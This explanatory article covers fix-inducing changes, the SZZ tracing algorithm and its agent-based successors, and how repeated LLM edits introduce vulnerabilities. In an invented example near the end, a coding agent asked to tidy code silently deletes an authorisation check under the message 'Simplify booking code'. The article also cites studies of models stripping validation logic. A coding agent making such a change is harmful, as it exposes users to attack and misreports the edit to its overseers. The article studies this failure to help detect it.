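# Fix-inducing changes and the vulnerabilities introduced by repeated LLM edits

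## What a fix-inducing change is, and why it matters for code edited by models

A fix-inducing change, also called a bug-introducing or bug-inducing change, is a software edit that causes a defect someone later has to fix. Since 2005, researchers have searched the version histories of large programs for such changes to learn which kinds of edit tend to go wrong. Others have measured how many mistakes reviewers catch before an edit goes in. People wrote nearly all the code in these studies, but large language models now write a large share of new code and often revise the same code many times. It is unclear how far the older findings apply to that code. The question matters most for vulnerabilities, which are defects an attacker can exploit.

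### A short history of a small program

In an invented example, a club has a forty-line program that sends its members the minutes of past meetings. A member's browser sends a file name, and the program opens that file in the folder of minutes and returns it. Ana wrote the program in January and keeps it in a version control system, which stores every change to the files. Each stored change is called a commit and includes an author, a date, a short message and the edited lines.

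In March, Ben edits six lines so that members can browse by year. The lines his change removes and adds are its diff. He opens a pull request, a proposal that others can read before the change enters the shared program. Ana reads the diff, a step called code review, and asks for a clearer variable name. She then merges the change, or accepts it into the shared program. Neither of them notices a defect in Ben's lines, which put every January meeting under the previous year. They also miss that minutes with a space in the file name no longer download. Developers call this a regression, because those downloads worked in February, before the change.

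In April, Chen edits the program so that it can open files in subfolders. The old code removed "../", which means "the folder above", from the requested name before opening the file. Chen's replacement opens the file without removing it. Every member still gets the minutes, but a stranger can now ask for a file two folders up and receive the club's passwords. This defect is a vulnerability because it lets someone do what the program should refuse. In September, a member who works in security tries this and files a bug report. Ana commits a fix that rewrites the line, which makes Chen's April commit a fix-inducing change.

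### The definition and the first findings

In *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?* (2005), Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller introduced the term "fix-inducing change" for a change that "later gets undone by a fix". Their procedure, which later researchers named SZZ after them, starts from a fix, finds the earlier changes that last touched the repaired lines, and uses the date of the bug report to rule out changes made too late to have caused the bug. A change can meet this definition without having caused the bug. In a short companion paper, *Don't Program on Fridays!*, they conceded that such a change introduced the bug "frequently, but not always".

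Śliwerski and colleagues applied the procedure to two open-source projects, the programming environment Eclipse and the browser project Mozilla, using their histories up to January 2005. The version-control system of the time recorded each file's change separately, as a revision. They therefore grouped revisions made by the same developer, at the same time and with the same message, into transactions, which are roughly today's commits. Eclipse had 78,954 transactions and Mozilla had 109,658.

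Large changes induced more fixes. In Eclipse the average fix-inducing transaction touched 7.5 files, against 2.6 for the others. In Mozilla the averages were 5.2 and 2.0. A few very large commits pull these averages up (the standard deviation for fix-inducing transactions in Eclipse was 44 files). Larger transactions also had more chances to be labelled fix-inducing, because one fix-inducing revision was enough. Suppose every revision in Eclipse carried the same independent risk of 11.4%, the project's average. A one-file transaction would then be labelled fix-inducing 11.4% of the time and a ten-file transaction about 70% of the time, even if both were made with equal care. It still makes sense to review large changes closely, but the share of fix-inducing commits is a poor measure of who edits more safely if one editor habitually makes bigger commits.

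The better-known finding concerns Fridays.

| % of revisions | Eclipse, fix-inducing | Eclipse, fixes | Mozilla, fix-inducing | Mozilla, fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 11.3 | 18.4 | 39.1 | 42.5 |
| Tuesday | 10.4 | 20.9 | 44.1 | 46.5 |
| Wednesday | 11.1 | 20.0 | 41.2 | 49.7 |
| Thursday | 12.1 | 22.3 | 40.8 | 45.9 |
| Friday | 12.2 | 24.0 | 46.2 | 48.4 |
| Saturday | 11.7 | 14.7 | 44.9 | 50.2 |
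| Sunday | 11.6 | 16.9 | 26.4 | 61.1 |
| Average | 11.4 | 20.8 | 41.5 | 48.5 |

Friday has the highest share of fix-inducing revisions in both projects, but in Eclipse it is only a tenth of a percentage point above Thursday. Much of the Eclipse effect also comes from Friday being the day with the most fixes, which were almost three times as likely as other changes to need a later fix. If every day had the average share of fixes, Friday's figure would fall to about 11.7%, level with Monday and below Thursday and the weekend. In Mozilla, the share of fixes on Fridays was ordinary, and the peak came instead from 55.6% of Friday's fixes inducing another fix, compared with 45.2% over the whole week.

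So the weekday is a weak proxy for something else, perhaps haste or tiredness. Later work looked at the time of day. *Abnormal Working Hours* (2017) cites a finding that commits made between midnight and 4 a.m. contain the most bugs and those made between 7 a.m. and noon the fewest. A model does not get tired, so there is no obvious reason for its edits to follow these patterns, except through the people who prompt it and check its work.

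### A label that comes afterwards

A change is called fix-inducing only after somebody finds the defect it introduced and fixes it. Nobody could have called Chen's April commit fix-inducing in May, although the code was just as dangerous then as in September. If the member with the security job had never joined the club, the commit would count as clean in any study of the program's history.

Many bug reports are never linked to code this way. In the 2005 data, only 27% of the bugs in Mozilla's database and 47% of those in Eclipse's had the status "fixed". Śliwerski and colleagues could link 55% of Mozilla's fixed bugs and 47% of Eclipse's to a change in the version history, or about 15% of all recorded bugs in Mozilla and 22% in Eclipse. Many of the rest were presumably duplicates or mistaken reports, but some were real defects whose causes stayed unlabelled. These percentages also leave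 out defects that nobody reported.

Whether a change is labelled fix-inducing therefore depends on how thoroughly developers find and record bugs, as well as on the quality of the code. Mozilla's rate of fix-inducing revisions was almost four times that of Eclipse, and the researchers left the reason for later work. Mozilla's code may have been riskier, but its developers also linked a larger share of their transactions to bug reports (44% against 29%), and more links lead to more labels. Older commits are also more likely to be labelled, because there has been more time to find their bugs. Coding agents are recent, so most of their commits are young, and any comparison with older human commits will make the agents look better than they are unless it corrects for age.

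### Chains of revisions

In the club's program three people edited each other's work. A revision chain is a sequence of edits in which a model starts each time from the code that its own previous edit produced. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, a test of coding agents on 36 programming problems, write it as a formula:

$$y_i = \pi_\theta(x_i, y_{i-1})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the agent, $x_i$ is the new specification at step $i$, and $y_{i-1}$ is the set of files the agent left at the previous step. The first step starts from an empty folder. Earlier conversation does not carry over, so the agent has to work out everything from the current code. In one problem, the agent builds a code-search tool for Python files, then has to add JavaScript and C++, and some steps later Go, Rust and Java. An agent that hard-coded Python into the first version has to rewrite its code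 each time. The researchers never replace the agent's code with a clean reference solution between steps, because early decisions would then no longer make later work harder.

They found that in 77% of the runs, complexity became more concentrated in functions that were already complicated. Human repositories got worse less often and by smaller margins. They measured the structure of code and did not directly measure security, and newer models have overtaken the fifteen they tested. Other researchers have built chains to study security. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) followed code through ten rounds of revision, and *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) used 96 chains. The latter lists removing validation logic, as Chen did in April, among the ways that refinement goes wrong.

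Chains of edits occur in at least three working arrangements, which leave very different traces. In a chat session, a person asks for code, runs it, pastes back the error message and asks for a correction. This may happen ten times, but the version history contains only what the person finally commits.

An agent working on one task edits the files, runs the tests and tries again without human intervention. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes single runs of more than six hours by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Such a run typically ends in one pull request. The agents on that project often squash their pull requests, which combines all the commits in each one into a single commit, so the intermediate steps don't appear in the main history.

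The same account covers the longest arrangement, in which agents maintain a whole repository for months. The OpenAI team began with an empty repository in late August 2025 and wrote none of the code by hand. Five months later it held about a million lines, from roughly 1,500 merged pull requests. People could review the pull requests but did not have to. The chain runs from commit to commit, and a researcher can follow it in the version history. Lopopolo also reports that Codex copies patterns already in the repository, including poor ones, so early flaws can spread along the chain. For a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up the results.

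### The question in two parts

Do model edits introduce vulnerabilities the way human edits introduce defects? Do the known limits of human review also apply when a model makes the edits?

In the first question, both the editor and the type of flaw change. Most of what researchers know about fix-inducing changes concerns ordinary bugs, which users run into and complain about. Ben's misfiled January meetings would annoy someone within a week, but Chen's vulnerability caused honest members no trouble for five months. A finding about human bugs could therefore fail to apply to model vulnerabilities because models edit differently or because vulnerabilities are discovered differently. Comparing model vulnerabilities with human bugs cannot separate these two causes.

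Early measurements are mixed. Using SZZ, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found no link between agents' pull requests and higher defect risk. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) used a coarser method and found that agent commits come just before human bug fixes less often than their share of all commits would predict. Neither result is strong evidence about vulnerabilities. Vibe Security Radar, a public tracker run at Georgia Tech, traces published vulnerabilities back to commits that show signs of AI tool use. According to InfoSecurity Magazine, it attributed at least 35 new vulnerabilities to AI-generated code in March 2026, up from six in January. These counts are not adjusted for the volume of AI-generated code, which was also growing fast in those months.

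The second question is whether reviewers miss the same share of problems in model-written changes as in human-written ones. Ana, for example, read Ben's diff in good faith and missed two defects in six lines. If the share is the same, the older research on review can guide decisions about model-written code. Three differences between models and human developers could make both comparisons unreliable.

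### Speed, memory and shared errors

Models edit much faster than people do. EconoTimes reported that more than 40% of the pull requests opened on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company merged eight times as much code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that lines of code overstate the real gain.

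Frequent merging makes defects harder to trace because they take time to surface. In Śliwerski and colleagues' worked example, 50 days passed between the faulty change and the bug report. At the OpenAI repository's average of about ten merges a day, about 500 pull requests would be merged in that time. Any of them might rewrite the faulty lines, so that they are attributed to a newer commit, or delete them before anyone noticed the fault.

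Producing code faster also strains review. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached that goal in ten months. The load on each reviewer also doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rates of reverts and fixes after merging stayed flat. That is somewhat reassuring, but a steady rate on twice the volume means twice as many bad changes, and people who read less closely may also find fewer changes to revert. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, a software company's account of its own engineering, similarly reports that merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74 and that incidents grew roughly in proportion.

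A coding agent also usually can't remember why an odd-looking line is there, whereas Ana might have remembered if she had made the April change herself. In a post that VentureBeat quoted, Anthropic wrote that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". An agent that has only the code to go on can mistake a safety check with no comment for clutter. Human projects have a milder form of this problem, since people forget and change jobs. As a partial remedy, Lopopolo's team wrote its design decisions and plans into the repository, where every new run could find them. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced another, a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and keeps selected notes. Both help only if a person or process has decided that the reason for a line is worth recording.

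Copies of a model share their errors, which is the difference older research prepares us for least. Ana, Ben and Chen have different blind spots, and that is much of the reason they review each other's work. Copies of one model have the same training, and even different models' training overlaps. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), researchers gave three models identical prompts for small automation programs. Every program that watched a folder for new files had a path traversal flaw, the same class as Chen's, whichever model had written it. The same error can therefore appear in thousands of unrelated projects, and a study that treats those projects as independent observations will overstate the certainty of its results.

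Shared errors also weaken review by other models. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), groups of models wrote and reviewed code over several rounds. The groups cut the overall rate of vulnerabilities by up to half. But among programs the reviewers judged fit to deploy, certain flaws became more common from round to round, and many of these were the same across models.

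## How to trace a defect back to the change that caused it

Most research on fix-inducing changes uses SZZ, a procedure by Śliwerski and colleagues, or one of its variants. SZZ starts from a fix because a fix shows which lines somebody later judged to be wrong. It takes little enough computation to run over a whole version history. On real projects, though, it finds only about 60% of the commits that introduced defects, and roughly half of the commits it returns are wrong. Tracers built on language-model agents in 2026 do considerably better.

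### The procedure

SZZ has five steps.

1. Find the commits that fix bugs. A fix may cite the number of a bug report in its message ("closes #12") or contain a word such as "fix" or "bug".
2. List the lines that each fix deletes or modifies. Version control stores a modified line as one deletion and one addition, so a list of deleted lines covers both.
3. Run blame on those lines as they stood just before the fix. Blame is a version-control query that gives the last commit to touch each line.
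4. Discard any commit dated after the bug report.
5. Return the remaining commits as the probable causes.

In symbols:

$$\mathrm{SZZ}(f) = \{\, \mathrm{blame}(\ell) : \ell \in D(f) \,\} \cap \{\, c : t(c) < t_r \,\}$$

Here $f$ is the fix, $D(f)$ is the set of lines it deletes, $t(c)$ is the date of commit $c$, and $t_r$ is the date of the bug report.

Errors in the first step, identifying the bug-fixing commits, carry into every later step. *A comprehensive evaluation of SZZ Variants through a developer-informed oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 38 Apache projects in which SZZ correctly identified only about half of the bug-fixing commits. Researchers who test SZZ usually start from known fixes, so their scores overstate the accuracy of a study that also has to find the fixes.

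### A boundary test in four commits

Suppose the club from the previous section also lets members book seats for its meetings, in a room with 30 chairs. The variable `booked` holds the number of seats already taken.

| Commit | Date | Author | Change | The line afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 May | Ana | Adds booking, with no limit | `accept();` |
| 2 | 9 May | Ben | Adds the limit | `if(booked<=30) accept();` |
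| 3 | 1 June | Chen | Runs a formatting tool | `if (booked <= 30) accept();` |
| 4 | 20 June | Ana | Fixes the limit | `if (booked < 30) accept();` |

Ben's test is off by one, so it still lets a member book when 30 seats are taken. On 18 June someone reports that 31 people turned up for 30 chairs. Ana's fix deletes the line, which Chen's formatting tool had changed since Ben wrote it. Blame therefore returns Chen's commit, commit 3, and the date check keeps it because it predates the report. SZZ returns this harmless commit and misses Ben's. If the report had arrived on 20 May and Ana had still fixed the bug in June, the date check would have removed commit 3 and SZZ would have returned nothing.

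In 2006, Kim and colleagues published a variant, AG-SZZ, that corrects this by ignoring changes to spacing, layout and comments. It follows the line through commit 3 and arrives at commit 2. AG-SZZ would fail if Chen had renamed `booked` to `seatsTaken`, because the words on the line would differ. Neto and colleagues introduced RA-SZZ in 2018. It uses a separate tool to recognise refactorings, which are changes to the structure of code that should not affect its behaviour, so it would skip the renaming and reach Ben's commit. Its refactoring detection works only for Java. Another variant, MA-SZZ, skips merges and changes to file permissions. When several candidate commits remain, R-SZZ keeps only the latest and L-SZZ only the largest.

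Blame can also run on single symbols instead of whole lines. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) presents 279 small artificial version histories in which the commit that caused the defect is known. One of them contains a test with a lower and an upper bound, both wrong, each written in a different commit. Line-by-line blame finds only the later commit, while symbol-by-symbol blame finds both. Over the whole set, symbol-by-symbol blame succeeded in 31 cases where line-by-line blame failed, and failed in 23 where line-by-line blame succeeded. In one of those 23, the fix changed `return locked;` to `return !locked;`. This fix only inserts an exclamation mark, so there is no deleted symbol for blame to trace.

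### Where tracing lines goes wrong

Reformatting is a fairly small part of the problem. In *AgenticSZZ*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) took 2,102 fixes whose causes were already known and checked where each cause lay relative to the commits that blame returns. Some bugs had more than one cause, so there were 2,272 causes in all.

| Where the true cause lies | Linux | GitHub projects | Apache projects | All |
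|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among the commits blame returns | 57.7% | 65.5% | 46.5% | 57.2% |
| Older than a blamed commit | 10.9% | 4.8% | 13.6% | 10.3% |
| Between a blamed commit and the fix | 14.0% | 18.8% | 32.9% | 17.7% |
| Nothing to blame, as the fix only adds lines | 17.2% | 10.4% | 4.2% | 14.1% |
| On a parallel branch | 0.3% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 0.7% |

Ben's commit would count as older than a blamed commit. Looking past cosmetic edits and refactorings can recover such causes, but these causes make up only a tenth of the total. When blame does return the true cause, it also returns other commits in 37% of cases.

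If a fix only adds lines, blame has nothing to look up. If Ana had repaired the April vulnerability by adding a line that rejects "../" and had left Chen's line as it was, SZZ would have returned no commit. Missing checks are a familiar kind of vulnerability, so this gap is important in the next section. The usual workaround is to run blame on the neighbouring lines. When Shi and colleagues blamed the two lines above and below each addition, the results included 54% of the causes that ordinary blame could not reach. In SZZBench, 14 of the histories with bugs of omission or deletion have fixes that only add code. Higo and colleagues ran four conventional tools on these 14 in nine configurations, and none returned any commits.

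The cause may also lie in another file. A developer might rename a function and forget to update the code that calls it. The fix then edits the calling code, whose history does not include the rename. For the Linux kernel, *AGENTSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened in 13.9% of 1,500 fixes. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) reports 5.5% in a sample of 200. The difference is too large to be explained by sampling chance, so both figures are best taken as rough.

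Developers often tidy nearby code while they repair a bug, and SZZ traces every line they delete, even those unrelated to the bug. This partly explains why plain SZZ returned 52 correct commits and 134 wrong ones for 79 Java fixes in *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026). The problem is worst in Apache projects, where blame returns an average of 3.3 commits per fix, compared with 1.7 for Linux.

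In some cases no edit was wrong. *How Bugs Are Born* (Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes bugs introduced by a change to the code from bugs that came from outside it, for instance from an external dependency. Imagine that the club's program sends reminders through a mail service, and after a year the service stops accepting the date format that Ben used. Ben's line was correct until then, but Ana has to edit it to fix the bug, so SZZ returns Ben's commit even though no commit caused the bug.

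A milder version happens inside a single repository. One commit adds a function that fails on an empty list, which does no harm because nobody passes it one. A year later another commit starts passing empty lists. Kondo and colleagues found four such cases among their 79 and confirmed each one by running a test that passed before the later commit, failed after it, and passed again after the fix.

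When one commit introduces a fault and another exposes it, researchers disagree on which is the cause. Lyu and colleagues instructed their tracer to ignore commits that merely expose an existing fault. Higo and colleagues required both commits, reasoning that the failure needs both. Kondo and colleagues dropped the four cases of this kind when they rebuilt their test set. The choice affects any comparison of editors because it determines whether a coding agent is at fault when it starts calling a fragile old function.

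### How researchers measure accuracy

According to Rosa and colleagues, nobody evaluated the original SZZ when it appeared, and the inventors of most variants checked the results by hand, often without having worked on the projects they were judging. Rosa and colleagues instead used the word of developers, some of whom name the commit that caused a bug in the message of the fix, as in "This fixes a bug introduced by 87a4d41". They searched about 24 million commits on GitHub from 2011 to early 2021 for such messages, checked the matches by hand, and kept 2,304. They call this set a developer-informed oracle. An oracle is a list of answers that testers treat as correct.

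Linux kernel developers record the causes of bugs more regularly. Since October 2013, they have marked bug fixes with a line that begins "Fixes:" and identifies the commit that introduced the bug. They use these tags to decide which older versions of the kernel need the fix. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2024), an earlier study that Lyu led, collected 76,046 pairs of fixes and causes from these tags. For a third common test set, researchers traced about 240 bugs in Apache projects to their causes by hand.

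These sources all probably under-represent hard cases, because a developer names the cause only after finding it. Some developers will also have found the cause by running blame, which would inflate the measured accuracy of any tool that does the same.

The usual scores are precision, recall and F1. If $B$ is the set of commits that caused a bug and $\hat{B}$ is the set a tool returns, then:

$$P = \frac{|B \cap \hat{B}|}{|\hat{B}|}, \qquad R = \frac{|B \cap \hat{B}|}{|B|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

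Plain SZZ scores zero on both precision and recall for the booking bug. If Ana's fix had also deleted an unrelated comment from Ben's commit, SZZ would have returned commits 2 and 3. Its precision would have been 0.5, its recall 1 and its F1 0.67, but only because the fix happened to touch that comment.

Researchers combine these scores over many fixes in two ways, and the results can differ enough to mislead. Risse and Böhme calculate precision and recall for each fix, then average them. Lyu and colleagues pool the commits returned for all fixes before calculating the scores. If SZZ returns twenty wrong commits for one fix, that counts as one bad result in the average but twenty in the pool. On the same 75 Java fixes, plain SZZ has an F1 of 0.57 by averaging and 0.40 by pooling, with a recall of 0.68 either way.

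By either measure, two decades of filters have barely improved SZZ. On Risse and Böhme's Linux sample, plain SZZ scored 0.54, AG-SZZ 0.52 and MA-SZZ 0.50. The filters handle the booking example correctly, but in real histories they presumably skip some commits that caused the bug. Keeping only the latest candidate commit helps more in some projects. On C programs from GitHub, with pooled counts, it raises F1 from 0.47 to 0.62 because it removes many false positives.

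### Agents that search the history

An agent-based tracer gives a language model access to the commit history and lets it choose what to inspect next. Its direct predecessor, LLM4SZZ (2025), follows a fixed sequence. The model picks the relevant statements in the fix, the tool runs blame on them, and the model then picks which of the resulting commits introduced the bug. On the Linux sample, LLM4SZZ raised F1 from 0.54 to 0.64.

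Risse and Böhme built two agents. One of them, SZZ-Agent, first shows the model the commits that blame returns and lets it answer "none of these". If the model gives that answer, the agent gathers the history of every file the fix touched and runs a binary search. The model reads the code at the midpoint of the history and judges whether the bug is already there. If it is, the search continues in the older half, and otherwise in the newer half. Once about 30 commits remain, the model picks one as the source of the bug.

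The researchers varied that cut-off and got the best score without the binary search. Simple-SZZ-Agent therefore puts all the candidate commits in a folder and asks the agent to find the one that introduced the defect. It matched or beat the more elaborate version on every dataset, at 43% lower cost per fix.

The agent can handle hundreds of candidate commits because it does not read them all. It picks a short string from the fix, typically about 21 characters, and searches the candidates for it. One Linux fix replaced a call to `fsleep()`, which the kernel must not use in that context. The agent searched for "fsleep" and found the commit that had added the call. Another fix added three lines and deleted none, so the agent searched for a function name from the commit message and found the commit that had introduced the function.

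About 48% of these searches used text from deleted lines, so the agent often did much the same job as blame. Another 44% used the commit message, which plain SZZ doesn't use at this stage. When Risse and Böhme withheld both the message and the diff of the fix, F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.48, below plain SZZ's score.

AgentSZZ, from Lyu and colleagues, has five search tools and written advice that the team drew from 50 Linux bugs. The advice is to start with blame, look past refactorings, and ask whether the bug would exist without the suspected commit. In one case, the fix changed a storage hardware driver, and blame led to a mechanical clean-up of the code. The agent then searched other files for the function involved, looked up its name from before the clean-up, and found the cause in a shared library rewritten four years before the fix.

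AgenticSZZ, from Shi and colleagues, first builds a graph of up to 200 candidate commits, linked by date and by the files and functions they changed. The agent then moves through this graph.

| F1 | Linux | GitHub, C | GitHub, Java | Apache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Averaged over fixes* | | | | |
| Plain SZZ | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| LLM4SZZ | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| SZZ-Agent | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
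| Simple-SZZ-Agent | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| *Pooled counts* | | | | |
| Plain SZZ | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| LLM4SZZ | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| AgenticSZZ | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| AgentSZZ | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

Scores in the upper half of the table can't be compared with those in the lower half. Even within the lower half, the scores don't show which agent has the better design, because the two agents used different language models.

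Kondo and colleagues ran a fairer comparison, in which every tracer that needs a language model used Claude Sonnet 5. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, with no special design for the task. They gave it a copy of the repository and a short request to identify the commit that introduced the bug. On the 79 Java fixes, Claude Code had a pooled F1 of 0.771, ahead of Simple-SZZ-Agent (0.696), AgentSZZ (0.685), SZZ-Agent (0.635), LLM4SZZ (0.606) and plain SZZ (0.392). It took about 50 seconds and 17 cents per fix.

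The agent hardly used blame, which made up 24 of its 1,808 Git commands. In 80% of runs, it first looked through the history and then opened individual commits. It also did not depend on well-written commit messages. When the researchers deleted every message from the repositories, the agent needed a third more commands, but F1 fell only to 0.751, which was not a statistically significant drop.

### Why the agents do better

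A stronger language model is not enough by itself. When Risse and Böhme gave LLM4SZZ the same model as SZZ-Agent, Claude Opus 4.5, its F1 on Linux rose only from 0.64 to 0.65. When Shi and colleagues switched to a newer DeepSeek model, LLM4SZZ rose only from 0.563 to 0.569 over all their datasets, while AgenticSZZ rose from 0.669 to 0.751. A model given only the commits that blame returns cannot choose one that is missing from the list. Of the 15 cases that Claude Code solved and LLM4SZZ missed, Kondo and colleagues found 11 in which the true cause was never among LLM4SZZ's candidates.

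An agent that is free to search as it chooses needs a capable model. Lyu and colleagues gave a general-purpose agent an ordinary command line and GPT-5-mini, a small model. It found fewer than one in six of the causes on every dataset, whereas the same model with their five tools found 71% on Linux. Shi and colleagues tried five models in AgenticSZZ, and only the two largest did better on all three datasets than a simple rule that returns the latest blamed commit. Claude Code probably succeeded with only a command line in large part because its model is stronger, and specialised tools may matter less as models improve.

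The agents may have memorized the answers, since the test cases are public and most are years old. Risse and Böhme checked this with 100 Linux fixes published after their model's training data ended. SZZ-Agent scored 0.81 on them, slightly higher than on the older fixes. The training data may have included the faulty commits, but not the tags that identify them as faulty. On the same fixes, Simple-SZZ-Agent scored 0.86 with a different agent framework and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 0.79 with a cheap model at four cents per fix.

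The message of a fix can also leak the answer in subtler ways that are harder to exclude. All the teams removed the identifier of the commit that introduced the defect. Kondo and colleagues found that 32 of their 79 messages contained other clues, such as the author, the date or a description of the faulty change, and they removed those too. On nearly the same Java fixes, Simple-SZZ-Agent scored 0.75 in its inventors' test and 0.70 in Kondo and colleagues' test. The extra cleaning may explain part of the drop, though the language model was also different.

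The oracle contains errors. Kondo and colleagues examined the 22 cases in which Claude Code disagreed with it in at least one of three runs. The agent was wrong in six cases and the oracle in seven, including a bug in Android code for which the oracle listed a change that affected only iOS. The other nine cases had no single right answer. So even a perfect tracer would have scored only about 0.9 on the original labels.

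After correcting four labels and dropping twelve cases, the researchers had 67 fixes, on which Claude Code scored 0.938. That score is biased upward because they looked for errors mainly where Claude Code had lost points. Simple-SZZ-Agent's score also rose, to 0.826, so the ranking probably reflects a real difference.

### What still defeats them

Causes in files that the fix did not touch are still the hardest to find. AgentSZZ found 37% of them across all datasets, compared with 14% for LLM4SZZ. Simple-SZZ-Agent cannot find any, because it searches only the histories of files that the fix touched. Within a file, causes are also harder to find when they are farther from the fix. On the Java fixes from GitHub, Simple-SZZ-Agent scored 0.86 when the fix and the cause changed the same function and 0.52 when they did not. For fixes that only add lines, AgentSZZ found 64% of the causes.

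The agents also struggle with bugs that have several causes, because they tend to name only one. Apache bugs have about 1.5 recorded causes on average, compared with 1.04 for Linux bugs, which helps to explain the low Apache scores. AgenticSZZ did no better than LLM4SZZ on Apache.

The most common error is to settle on a plausible commit that is related to the defect but did not introduce it. Lyu and colleagues read 50 of AgentSZZ's mistakes. In 24, the agent chose a nearby, related commit instead of the one that first introduced the fault, and in 11 it stopped at a later follow-up or refactoring. In a similar failure, Claude Code chose the commit that added the code in question and never looked at a later one that removed the timezone settings the code relied on.

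Nobody has yet published results for these agents on SZZBench, which could show more exactly which conditions make them fail. But its total score needs careful interpretation, because a rule that always picks the second commit passed 160 of the 279 histories, while PyDriller, a conventional tool, passed 161.

The agent's confidence is a poor guide to whether a single answer is right. AgentSZZ marked 40 of its 50 mistakes as high confidence. Repeating the search is more informative. In 68 of the 79 Java cases, Claude Code gave the same answer in all three runs, and that answer matched the oracle in 57 of them (84%). In the other 11 cases, only 9 of the 33 runs matched. Three runs cost about 50 cents, and a disagreement between them is a good reason to have a person read the history.

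## What changes when the defect is a vulnerability

The tools in the previous section do worse on vulnerabilities than on ordinary bugs. In *VICBench*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2026) traced 100 known vulnerabilities in 88 Python, Java and C++ projects to the commits that introduced them, and tested two tools on them. LLM4SZZ reached an F1 of 0.40, compared with about 0.5 to 0.65 on ordinary bugs, and about seven in ten of the commits it returned were wrong. V-SZZ, an SZZ variant designed for vulnerabilities, reached 0.33 on the 40 Java and C++ cases. Part of the gap may come from the large fixes in this set (39 changed lines on average), but vulnerabilities also leave weaker clues in the commit history.

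### Why the clues are weaker

Many vulnerability fixes only add a missing check, so there is no deleted line to blame. In *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 21% of the 1,542 patches for C and C++ programs only add lines. The share was 24% among the 755 Linux kernel vulnerabilities in *TraceVIC* (Tanish, Okhravi and colleagues, 2026), but 13% among the 783 vulnerabilities in *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It was 14% for ordinary bugs, so add-only fixes explain at most part of the difference.

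When a fix does delete a line, that line may be harmless. Qi and colleagues describe an overflow in ksmbd, the Linux kernel's file-sharing server. The fix adds a test for a too-small length, `nt_len`, to an existing `if` statement. This modifies the `if` line, so SZZ traces that line. The fix does not touch the dangerous statement, which uses `nt_len` later in the function.

The flaw may also be as old as the file. Tanish and colleagues dropped 89 of their original 1,349 cases because the code was in files of more than 5,000 lines that had been added whole in a single commit. A tracer can identify that commit, but identifying it does little to show which decision was wrong. In VICBench, the introducing commits changed 253 lines on average, over six times as many as the fixes. The Linux kernel's Git history begins with one huge import of older code. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in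 the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) excluded vulnerabilities traced to this import because they originated earlier.

Finally, several harmless-looking commits may combine to produce the flaw. Suppose one commit adds a function that looks up any member's phone number. The function doesn't check who is asking, because it is meant for a page that only administrators can open. A later commit calls it from a public page, assuming that it does check. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, a large study of how flaws arise and disappear, found that the average vulnerability took at least four contributing commits. Some of these counts are higher, however, because a single entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities can cover the same flaw in several places. CVE-2019-10207, for example, covers a check missing from several manufacturers' Bluetooth drivers. Five commits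 had introduced that flaw over eight years.

### A simplification that drops a check

Suppose the club's members can also cancel their bookings. On 3 July, Ben commits this function:

```
void cancel(User user, Booking booking) {
    if (booking.owner != user) return;
    remove(booking);
}
```

The second line is an authorisation check, which tests whether the user is allowed to cancel the seat. On 10 August, Ana asks a coding agent to tidy the booking code. The agent merges two similar functions elsewhere in the file, deletes the check and describes its commit as "Simplify booking code". Members can still cancel their own seats, so nobody notices. On 30 October, a member reports that somebody else has cancelled her seat, and on 2 November Ana restores the check.

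Ana's fix adds one line and deletes none. The set of deleted lines, $D(f)$, is empty, so $\mathrm{SZZ}(f)$ is empty too. Blaming the neighbouring lines instead is worse than returning nothing, because Ben wrote the lines above and below the check, so blame returns his July commit, which added the check.

A tracer has to look for the deletion instead. The Git command `git log -S` lists every commit that changed how often a given string occurs in the code. For `booking.owner != user`, it lists Ben's commit, which added the string; the agent's, which introduced the vulnerability by removing it; and Ana's, which restored it.

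This search works only because Ana restored Ben's exact wording. If Ben had written `!isOwner(user, booking)`, a search for Ana's line would find nothing older than her own fix. The tracer would then have to compare what successive versions allow, by asking of each one whether a member can cancel somebody else's booking. Let $v(c)$ be 1 if the code has the flaw after commit $c$ and 0 if it does not, and let $p(c)$ be the commit just before $c$. The tracer needs a commit for which

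$$v(p(c)) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad v(c) = 1.$$

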